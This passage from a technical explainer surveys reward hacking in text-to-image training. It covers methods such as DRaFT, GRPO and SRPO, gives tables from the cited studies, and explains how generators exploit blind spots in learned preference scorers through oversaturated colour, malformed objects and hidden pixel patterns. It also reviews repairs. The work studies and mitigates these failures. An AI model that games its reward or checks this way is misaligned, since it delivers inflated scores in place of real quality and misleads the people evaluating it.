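Here x is the whole image. ∇_x s gives the direction in which to change the pixels to raise the score, and ∂x/∂θ describes how the weights affect those pixels. Score-only methods treat the scorer as a black box and make the steps that led to high scores more likely.

### DRaFT and ReFL

ReFL, a gradient-based method that Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, runs most of the denoising steps normally and stops at a random late step. It then predicts the finished picture and adjusts the generator along the gradient of that picture's score. To prevent rapid overfitting, it also keeps training the generator on ordinary captioned images. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of scorers, people preferred the trained generator to the original 52.9% of the time when the scorer was HPS, 56.9% when it was PickScore and 58.4% when it was ImageReward. All three are lower than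 the figures for best-of-64 selection with the same scorers, though the trained generator needs only one image per prompt.

DRaFT, a training method from Clark and colleagues, scores the finished picture and passes the gradient back through the denoising steps. They found that passing it through only the last step worked better than passing it through all 50, because gradients tend to explode over a long chain. The training still affected every step, since a diffusion model uses the same weights throughout.

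DRaFT, which follows the scorer's gradient, raised the LAION predictor's score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which uses only the score. A short DRaFT run took about an hour and a half on four of Google's TPU chips.

DRaFT's scores show how much training can change a generator. The table gives average HPSv2 scores on the 0–100 scale, with DRaFT's most efficient version in the last two rows.

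| Generator | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| GLIDE | 23.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 27.0 |
| SDXL Base 0.9 | 27.7 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 27.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on PickScore | 28.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on HPSv2 | 35.4 |

Training on HPSv2 raised the score by 8.4 points, almost twice the gap between GLIDE and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rise that large means people would prefer the generator's picture after training to its picture before training 99.98% of the time. Hardly any pair of real generators differs that much, so the score had probably moved far outside the range where it had been tested against human choices.

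Some of the gain was real. Training on PickScore also raised the HPSv2 score by 1.8 points. Clark and colleagues trained another version on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION predictor, and it almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, which the original model did less than half the time. But it also produced elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

Clark and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss of variety they saw with the LAION predictor alone. They randomly switched off up to 95% of the values inside the predictor during training, but the generator still produced nearly identical pictures. This is expected if the predictor had the linear head described earlier, because dropping values at random changes a linear score from one step to the next but not on average, so the generator still moves towards the same target. Rewarding differences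 between images made them more varied but overly stylized.

These experiments date from 2023 and used an old generator. Newer work more often uses score-only training, which has similar problems.

### Learning from scores alone

One popular score-only method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several images for the same prompt and compares their scores. Each image gets an advantage

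Aᵢ = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ

where s̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose four images have HPSv2 scores of 27.1, 27.2, 27.3 and 27.4. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 would give the same advantages, although the Bradley–Terry formula would predict almost no preference between images in the first group and near-certain preferences in the second.

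*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) argues that dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the scores, makes reward hacking likely. CLIP and HPSv2.1 tend to give very similar scores to images from the same prompt, so the division turns meaningless differences into strong training signals.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) makes the same argument. It reports that when HPSv2 was the reward, the score kept rising throughout, but the images became severely oversaturated at around step 160. Training on UnifiedReward, a scorer built on a vision-language model, gave the images an unnaturally dark style. The problem appeared earlier with HPSv2, which *Pref-GRPO* links to HPSv2's smaller spread of scores.

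As in best-of-n selection, the effect depends on how much of the variance within the group comes from bias. A small spread can't be the whole explanation, because spread depends on the units. Multiplying every HPSv2 score by 100 would make the spread 100 times larger and leave the advantages unchanged. Early in training, the images may differ in important ways, such as whether the subject is intact. Once the generator has fixed the faults the scorer can detect, most of the remaining differences in score may be errors, but dividing by σ keeps the updates as large as before.

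### Janus-Pro trained on HPSv2

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed study of what training does to the pictures. They trained Janus-Pro, DeepSeek's image generator, separately on several rewards. One was HPSv2, which they call HPS. Another was Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present, and a third was a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether the image fits the prompt. They also trained Janus-Pro on HPSv2 and the detector together. During training, they tracked all these measures and several others.

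Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and LAION predictor scores, but the object detector's score and the measure of fit to the prompt clearly fell. PickScore did not rise consistently. The backgrounds became vibrant and the colours striking, often to the point of oversaturation. The runs lasted about 3,000 steps, but with HPSv2 the measures began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

By contrast, training on the detector or the vision-language model made the requested objects appear more reliably, in simpler scenes, but lowered the aesthetic and preference scores.

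All the trained versions produced malformed objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. These faults also appeared when the reward was an object detector, so rewards that favour vivid colour can't be the only cause. None of the rewards reliably penalized such faults, so training put little pressure on the model to remove them.

To test this directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but people had judged that only one contained artifacts. The table shows how often each scorer rated the clean image higher, counting ties as half.

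| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

HPSv2's result is consistent with guessing. The LAION predictor gave the flawed image the higher score more often than chance would explain (p ≈ 0.02). Some of the errors were large. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPSv2 scored the clean image 22.7 and the flawed one 29.0, which implies a 99.8% chance that people would prefer the flawed one.

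The test doesn't show that either scorer rewards malformed objects themselves. If the flawed images were also more colourful, a scorer that ignored the flaws could still choose them more than half the time. ImageReward's better result fits its annotation guidelines, which stressed fidelity, but 68% still leaves many errors for training to exploit.

Other results in the same study suggest that the trained generators did not simply get worse. Hong and colleagues tested them on three benchmarks that use language models as judges. WISE uses prompts that require knowledge of the world, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", where the picture should show mooncakes. LMM4LMM rates image quality and fit to the prompt, and EvalAlign's faithfulness score measures how accurate and realistic the content is. The two versions of Janus-Pro have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

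| Benchmark | 1B, before | 1B, after HPSv2 | 7B, before | 7B, after HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE, overall | 0.278 | 0.359 | 0.469 | 0.451 |
| WISE, fit to the prompt | 0.242 | 0.296 | 0.434 | 0.416 |
| WISE, realism | 0.355 | 0.452 | 0.547 | 0.475 |
| WISE, aesthetics | 0.379 | 0.612 | 0.553 | 0.653 |
| LMM4LMM, overall | 0.911 | 0.931 | 0.981 | 0.956 |
| EvalAlign, faithfulness | 0.764 | 0.757 | 0.869 | 0.854 |

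After training on HPSv2, the smaller generator improved on WISE and LMM4LMM, even in realism, while the larger one got worse on everything except aesthetics. A plausible reason is that the smaller generator started with cruder faults, some of which HPSv2 could detect. The larger one had fewer of these to fix, so more of its gain in score had to come from the scorer's bias. The language models that act as judges may also give higher scores to images with vivid colour, which would inflate the results for both generators.

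### Checks with held-out scorers and people

A scorer's errors can't be detected from its own scores. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) compared two ways of training on PickScore. Both reached almost the same score, 22.82 and 22.78, but one won 70% of comparisons of image quality. The usual check is therefore a held-out scorer, one that isn't used in training.

In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) adjusted the starting noise of a one-step FLUX generator for 500 steps to raise the LAION predictor's score, using animal names as prompts. They also tracked two held-out scorers, HPSv2 and ImageReward. Without any limit on the noise, the LAION score rose while the two held-out scores fell steadily, and the pictures developed cartoon-like artifacts.

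Part of the damage probably came from the unusual noise rather than the reward, but the LAION predictor still gave these pictures higher scores. When Hwang and colleagues used PickScore as the reward, the held-out scores rose at first and then levelled off.

Shekhar and Zhang (2025), in *ROCM*, varied how far training could move a generator from its starting point. They subtracted a penalty from the reward:

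objective = s − β D

where D measures how much the trained generator differs from the original and β sets the strength of the penalty. They trained one generator for each value of β, with 10,000 steps each.

With a strong penalty, the reward model's prediction of how often people would prefer the new pictures was about right. As β decreased, the actual preference rose more slowly than the predicted one, peaked at β = 10⁻⁴ and then fell while the prediction kept rising. The colour example leads us to expect this pattern. The paper doesn't explain how it collected the human judgments behind this curve. Its user study, with 10 participants, compared different models.

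The held-out scores give a milder picture. The table shows the results of training on HPSv2, with and without a penalty.

| Generator | PickScore | LAION predictor | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.18 | 6.01 | 0.02 |
| Trained without a penalty | 21.29 | 6.54 | 0.30 |
| Trained with a penalty | 21.69 | 6.39 | 0.65 |

Even without a penalty, the trained generator scored higher than the original on all three scorers. But the version trained with a penalty scored higher still on PickScore and ImageReward, which indicates that training without one had gone too far. The LAION predictor ranked the two versions in the opposite order, presumably because it gives high scores to some of the same image features as HPSv2. A developer who used only the LAION predictor as a check would have chosen the more heavily gamed generator.

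Training on a learned score can also improve images by human standards. *Z-Reward* (2026) trained a generator on a newer scorer that rates realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and fit to the prompt. In a blind evaluation on prompts not used in training, people preferred the trained generator overall. A rising score can therefore accompany better pictures, but human judges are needed to confirm the improvement.

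### Hidden pixel changes and visible tastes

Oversaturation is easy to see, but changes that people hardly notice can also raise a score. This is similar to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

For a small change δ to an image x, the score is approximately

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + Σ δᵢ ∂s/∂xᵢ

where the sum runs over every colour value of every pixel. If no value may change by more than ε, the best choice is to move each one by ε in whichever direction raises the score. The gain is then

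ε Σ |∂s/∂xᵢ|

CLIP's 224 × 224 input contains 150,528 colour values. Suppose changing any one of them by one brightness level out of 256 moves the score by 0.00002 points. If every change raises the score, together they add about 3 points, and the picture looks the same to a person. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.008 points.

Best-of-n selection can't exploit this weakness much. Choosing the best of 64 random patterns would add about 0.02 points, less than a hundredth of the gain from following the gradient. Gradient-based training can exploit it more easily, but the generator still has to produce the pattern using the same weights for every image, and it can't change each pixel independently.

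Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that reward hacking is a form of adversarial attack. They measured how much a score can drop when the image changes by a small distance h:

sharpness = average of [s(x) − min s(x + δ)], with ‖δ‖ < h

To a first approximation, this is h times the length of the gradient. A high value means that tiny changes have a large effect on the score.

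Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked sharpness, or how sensitive HPSv2 was to tiny changes, during training. They used PickScore and ImageReward as stand-ins for human preference. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so these held-out scores tended to be lower when sharpness was higher.

This fits the adversarial account but doesn't establish it. The measurements were taken during training, and two quantities that both change over time can be correlated without one causing the other. Sharpness would also rise if training moved the images into a region where HPSv2 is generally unreliable, even if they contained no hidden pattern.

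The same study compared four gradient-based methods, all using HPSv2 as the reward. These are the results on one set of prompts.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24.0 | 21.02 | −0.15 |
| AlignProp | 25.1 | 20.98 | −0.03 |
| DRaFT-LV | 25.6 | 20.96 | −0.06 |
| DRTune | 30.6 | 21.34 | 0.48 |
| ReFL | 31.1 | 21.57 | 0.54 |

Kim and Sim describe the results for AlignProp and DRaFT-LV as mild reward hacking, but PickScore fell by at most 0.06 points and ImageReward rose. The two methods that raised HPSv2.1 most also raised both held-out scores most. Held-out scores evidently depend on how a method reaches a high HPSv2.1 score as well as on how high that score is.

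Clark and colleagues trained a generator to draw a mouse that an ImageNet classifier would label as a cat. The animals it drew were roughly mouse-shaped but had cat-like textures. This case falls between hidden patterns and obvious ones, because a person can see the texture but would still call the animal a mouse.

Slightly blurring an image, or switching to a scorer with a different backbone, should remove much of the gain from a hidden pattern, because the pattern depends on exact pixel values and on one network's gradient. Saturated colours or attractive faces would survive the blurring, and another scorer trained on similar human choices might reward them too. In Hong and colleagues' runs, the LAION predictor's score rose along with HPSv2's as the colours became stronger, which suggests that both scorers reward strong colours. Shekhar and Zhang found that training on the LAION predictor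 without a penalty produced very noisy, incoherent images, which looks more like the training exploited fine pixel patterns.

Score-only methods never receive the scorer's gradient, so they have much less chance of finding hidden patterns. They still produced the oversaturated images in *Pref-GRPO* and the malformed objects in Hong and colleagues' study. Generators could therefore still game a scorer that was insensitive to tiny pixel changes.

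## Which repairs work and what they show about the cause

Each attempted repair removes one possible cause of the scorers' errors and leaves the others in place, so its results are evidence about the cause. The five main candidates are a head too small to weigh qualities sensibly, frozen features that leave out detail, noisy ratings, raters' shared taste, and the use of one number for many qualities. The people who tested the repairs below also invented them, so the reported gains may be somewhat overstated.

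### Cancelling the prompt-free term

SRPO, the training method of Shen and colleagues, scores each image twice, with a different phrase added to the same prompt. One phrase describes a wanted quality, such as realism, and the other an unwanted one, such as the look of computer graphics. If t₊ and t₋ are the two extended prompts, the reward is

r(x) = s(x, t₊) − s(x, t₋) = T f(x) · [g(t₊) − g(t₋)]

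Both prompt embeddings contain the average ḡ, so the prompt-free term cancels. If a scorer's bias toward red tones or smooth skin is equally strong under both phrases, it disappears from the reward without anyone having to identify it first. The attractiveness correction, by contrast, needs a separate measure of attractiveness.

The subtraction also cancels whatever else the two prompts share. If each phrase shifts every prompt's embedding by a fixed amount, the reward no longer depends on whether the picture shows what the prompt asked for. The generator then has to rely on what it learned earlier to produce the requested content. In practice, its GenEval score, which measures whether pictures show that content, fell only from 0.678 to 0.665.

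Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with several methods, all using HPSv2.1 as the reward. Ten trained annotators rated pictures for 500 prompts on a four-level scale, with five annotators per prompt. The table gives the share of ratings at the top level, "excellent", and HPSv2.1 scores on the 0–100 scale.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.9 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
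| ReFL | 29.8 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 29.6 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 29.7 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 29.4 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 28.9 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

DanceGRPO, a score-only method, raised the HPSv2.1 score by 0.8 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people should prefer its pictures about 69% of the time with that gain, yet the share of excellent ratings fell. SRPO left the HPSv2.1 score unchanged and raised the share of excellent ratings more than fivefold.

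Direct-Align is the most useful comparison, because it is SRPO's training procedure with the ordinary score as the reward. It did slightly worse than no training, so the procedure alone can't explain SRPO's result. But SRPO also trained for a third as long, 5.3 GPU-hours instead of 16, so it had less time to exploit the scorer.

SRPO's added phrase was meant to increase realism, which the annotators were also rating, so some of the gain may come from the phrase itself rather than from the cancellation. Training with the wanted phrase alone would separate the two effects. Shen and colleagues say that such training leaves the scorer's biases in place, but they didn't include that variant in their human ratings.

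SRPO works only with phrases the scorer has learned to recognize. "Painting", the most frequent word in HPSv2's training prompts, gave the best results, while the rarer "Cyberpunk" produced grid-like artifacts. Aesthetic scorers take no prompt, so for Aesthetic Predictor V2.5 Shen and colleagues instead subtracted the score of a slightly noisy copy of the image. They report less reward hacking, but their evidence is sample pictures.

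### Combining scorers

A developer can also average several scorers and hope that their errors cancel. Suppose that K scorers have errors of equal variance σ², with a correlation of ρ between any two of them. The error of their average then has variance

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

When the scorers' errors correlate at ρ = 0.5, averaging nine scorers reduces the typical error by 25%, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than 29%. Averaging just two scorers with opposite biases, whose errors correlate at −0.5, halves the typical error.

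Yuan and colleagues tried an ensemble for inpainting, where HPSv2 gave brighter and more vivid results than PickScore. They ranked each set of candidate images with several scorers, averaged the ranks, and trained on the best and worst candidates. GPT-4's quality rating was 82.2 with BrushNet, about half a point lower than with PickScore alone, and 84.6 with FLUX.1 Fill, 0.1 points lower than with HPSv2 alone. The ensemble therefore came close to the better single scorer with both generators, which is useful if a developer doesn't know in advance which scorer suits a generator.

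Yuan and colleagues say that the ensemble's brightness, composition and colour fall "squarely between" those of PickScore and HPSv2. In their figures for BrushNet, though, the ensemble is about three quarters of the way from PickScore to HPSv2, possibly because most of its other scorers favour the same kinds of images as HPSv2. They also found that the simple ensemble still allowed reward hacking, and proposed a calibrated version.

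Mixing rewards can change the direction of training, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and opposing gradients cancel. Shen and colleagues' claim that mixing changes only the size of the rewards is therefore too strong. But gradients in the same direction add up, and if none of the scorers detects malformed hands, their average doesn't either.

### A separate reward for intact objects

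Hong and colleagues found such a shared blind spot when they trained Janus-Pro using both HPSv2 and an object detector as rewards. The model improved more steadily than with either reward alone, but its pictures were still oversaturated and contained malformed objects.

They then built ArtifactReward, which asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The model itself needs no further training. An automatic procedure rewrites the question until the answers best match human labels on about 200 images. The final question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is

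R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the model gives to each answer.

On the 202 pairs of clean and flawed pictures, ArtifactReward was 80% accurate, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best existing scorer. The 80% figure may be a little high if the images used to tune the question came from the same collection.

The table shows what happened when Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to the training of the larger Janus-Pro. The scores are from WISE, with GPT-4o as the judge.

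| Trained on | Fit to the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPSv2, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 raised realism far above its original level but erased about 70% of HPSv2's gain in aesthetics. Hong and colleagues attribute the loss to less exaggerated colour. Adding the detector instead improved the fit to the prompt more than ArtifactReward did. Each extra reward mainly improved the quality it was designed to measure.

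ArtifactReward and the judge are both vision-language models, so they may overlook the same faults, and the study has no human ratings of the trained generators. An accuracy of 80% also means that one pair in five is misjudged, and longer training could exploit those errors.

### Smoothing the reward

Kim and Sim tried to remove the gains that come from hidden pixel patterns. Their method replaces the score of an image with the lowest score of any image within a small distance h:

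s̃(x) = min s(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ < h

An exact search would be slow, so the method takes one step against the gradient. To a first approximation, this gives

s̃(x) ≈ s(x) − h ‖∇s(x)‖

An image whose score depends on a precise pattern scores lower after a slight change, because the change destroys the pattern. The method also makes a similar small change to the generator's weights.

Smoothing assumes that a scorer is most reliable where its score changes slowly. This is reasonable for hidden patterns, but not for taste. If a scorer adds the same amount for each equal increase in colour strength, the slope is the same everywhere. Smoothing then subtracts the same constant from every score, and training still makes the colours stronger, as before.

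Kim and Sim added smoothing to four gradient-based methods that trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2. The held-out PickScore and ImageReward scores rose in every case, with the largest change for AlignProp. On HPSv2's test prompts, ordinary AlignProp lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, while the smoothed version raised it to 21.53. The effect on PickScore was very small with a stronger generator, Stable Diffusion 3. On the same prompts, that generator scored 22.40 before reward training, 22.37 after ReFL without smoothing, and 22.41 after ReFL with smoothing.

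The HPSv2.1 score itself also rose in every case, from 24.9 to 32.0 for AlignProp. If hidden patterns had been inflating the score, we would expect removing them to lower it or at least slow its rise. Smoothing may simply have made training more effective, which would also explain the better held-out scores.

In a study with 17 people, the smoothed version won 57% to 68% of comparisons against the same training method without smoothing. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the study is too small for firm conclusions. It also doesn't compare either version with the untrained generator, so it can't show whether training helped.

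### Five million votes

If noisy or scarce ratings were the main problem, a much larger dataset should help a lot. The scorer in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* is a test of this. Its developers removed careless voters and poor prompts, then trained it on about 5 million Arena votes. Its backbone, Qwen3.6-27B, is nearly four times the size of HPSv3's, and its head is a single linear layer.

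During training, the developers randomly changed each image's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5%, shifted its hue slightly and added faint pixel noise. A picture 2% brighter than its rival could end up darker, so tiny differences in brightness became an unreliable cue. Differences of 20% remained, so the scorer could still learn that people like bright pictures. The developers did not compare this scorer with one trained without the random changes, so the effect of these changes is unknown.

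Training with this scorer didn't reliably improve either of two strong generators. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each trained generator with its original version on 1,000 prompts. FLUX.2-dev, with the scorer as its only reward, won 50.7% of comparisons at its best checkpoint. Ideogram 4, which was also rewarded for rendering requested text correctly, won 26.6%. On FLUX.2-dev, the reward kept rising while the pictures followed the prompt less and less closely. The paper attributes this to the single score, in which better aesthetics can make up for missing content.

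The developers therefore added two checklists for the same kind of judge. One has about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt about whether the picture shows what the user asked for. The other checks for unwanted additions, but only when the prompt leaves little creative freedom. FLUX.2-dev's win rate rose to 64.2%.

With the checklists in place, the developers also varied the number of votes used to train the scorer.

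| Votes | Win rate of the trained generator |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | 64.2% |

Using 560 times as many votes added only 10.5 percentage points, while adding the checklists to the full scorer added 13.5. The advantage of the larger dataset also depends on the judge. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, the model trained with PickScore and the checklists won 61.1% of comparisons, and the model trained with the new scorer and the same checklists won 56.1%.

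Even the combined reward produced new faults. In 205 failures, the developers found two recurring problems: garbled text that nobody had requested, and photorealistic pictures for prompts that asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They added detectors for both and used them as a veto. If z is the preference score relative to the average and v is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the new score is

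z̄ = z − v · max(z, 0)

Under the veto, a picture that the detectors find faulty loses any above-average preference score, but a picture without the fault gains nothing. When the developers instead added the detectors' verdicts as an ordinary reward, the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto. An ordinary reward gives the generator one more score to raise at the expense of the others.

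The veto alone did not improve on the 64.2% achieved without detectors, but averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without the veto gave 66.0%. In blind votes on the public leaderboard, the averaged generator scored 69 Elo points above the original FLUX.2-dev, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. This is the best human evidence that the combined rewards help.

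### Written criteria

*AutoRubric-T2I* dispenses with a trained preference scorer. Gemini 3 Flash examines 256 pairs of images with known human choices and writes general rules that might explain them. A second vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then estimates the probability pⱼ that an image satisfies rule j. A logistic regression gives each rule a weight wⱼ and discards the less useful ones, leaving about 20. The score is

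s = Σ wⱼ pⱼ

On MMRB2, a test set of pairs from recent generators, the rules learned from HPSv3's dataset predicted 62.5% of human choices and HPSv3 predicted 59.4%. But on HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 predicted 74.0% and the rules predicted 63.9%.

The rules did better as a training reward. The table shows how well Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium followed short prompts on two benchmarks.

| Reward | TIIF | UniGenBench++ |
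|---|---|---|
| no training | 65.3 | 61.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 58.8 |
| Rules from HPSv3's dataset | 71.6 | 62.7 |

In one example, the prompt asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, and the generator trained on HPSv3 added a person. HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score.

Thirty graduate students also chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts. They picked the one from the generator trained on the rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The instructions encouraged them to check objects and spatial relations, which probably favoured a reward made of explicit criteria.

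Because the rules are in plain English, anyone can read what the regression learned. With HPSv3's data, it gave the largest weight, 1.52, to a rule favoring "realistic and sophisticated lighting", such as cinematic lighting. Another rule, with a weight of 0.76, puts "compositional impact and atmospheric depth" ahead of literal accuracy when the picture looks much better. Three rules against leaving out requested objects have weights of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02.

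All else equal, a picture that meets the lighting rule but breaks those three rules scores 0.90 points higher than one that breaks the lighting rule but meets the three. Some other rules also reward following the prompt, so this comparison doesn't describe the whole score. But 256 human choices were evidently enough to bring back the preference for polish, and because the score is a weighted sum, good lighting can again make up for a missing object.

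Judges that work from written criteria also make errors that preference scorers are less likely to make. A generator can satisfy a checklist too literally. In one example from the Arena developers, the prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on a preference score and a checklist of requested content also put a solid wooden horse on the table, presumably because that made the toys easier to recognize. When the developers penalized unrequested additions for every prompt, a background turned flat white. Training on the checklist of requested content alone gave a win rate of 36.6%, because the pictures lost detail and style.

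Such judges also use far more computation than a CLIP-based scorer. *AutoRubric-T2I* estimates that scoring one image against 20 rules takes about 3,400 times as much.

### Which explanations fit the results

The small head explains little about why scorers other than the LAION predictor are easy to game. HPSv3 has a non-linear head and still often scores a polished picture above one that matches the prompt. The Arena scorer has a linear head, but its developers could train the 27-billion-parameter backbone along with it, so it doesn't have the limits of a head on frozen CLIP features.

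Frozen features explain missed faults better than they explain the bias towards polish. A newer vision-language model can detect many malformed objects that the LAION predictor and HPSv2 miss, so a better backbone probably helps a scorer detect faults. But HPSv3 has a larger backbone, with every parameter trained, and is still biased towards polish. Even when a backbone makes a fault detectable, the human choices used in training determine how much the fault lowers the score.

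Noise in the ratings matters somewhat, since more votes gave better generators. But more votes also cover more prompts and styles, so not all of the gain comes from less noise. Even with all 5 million votes, training on the score alone made pictures follow the prompt less well.

A shared taste fits the results on colour and polish best. It explains why averaging scorers helps only partly and why rules fitted to human choices reward cinematic lighting. It also fits SRPO's large gain, because SRPO cancels the term that contains any taste that is the same for every prompt. The request for realism may account for some of that gain, though. A shared taste doesn't explain the malformed objects, because people dislike them.

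The checklist and ArtifactReward results support the last explanation, that one number has to cover too many qualities. Separate measures improved qualities that the preference score had neglected. But all these methods still combine their measures into one number before training, so how they are combined must matter too. The veto and the ordinary reward used the same detectors, yet their win rates differed by 11 points. The problem seems to be less the single number than adding up qualities so that a gain in one can offset a loss in another.
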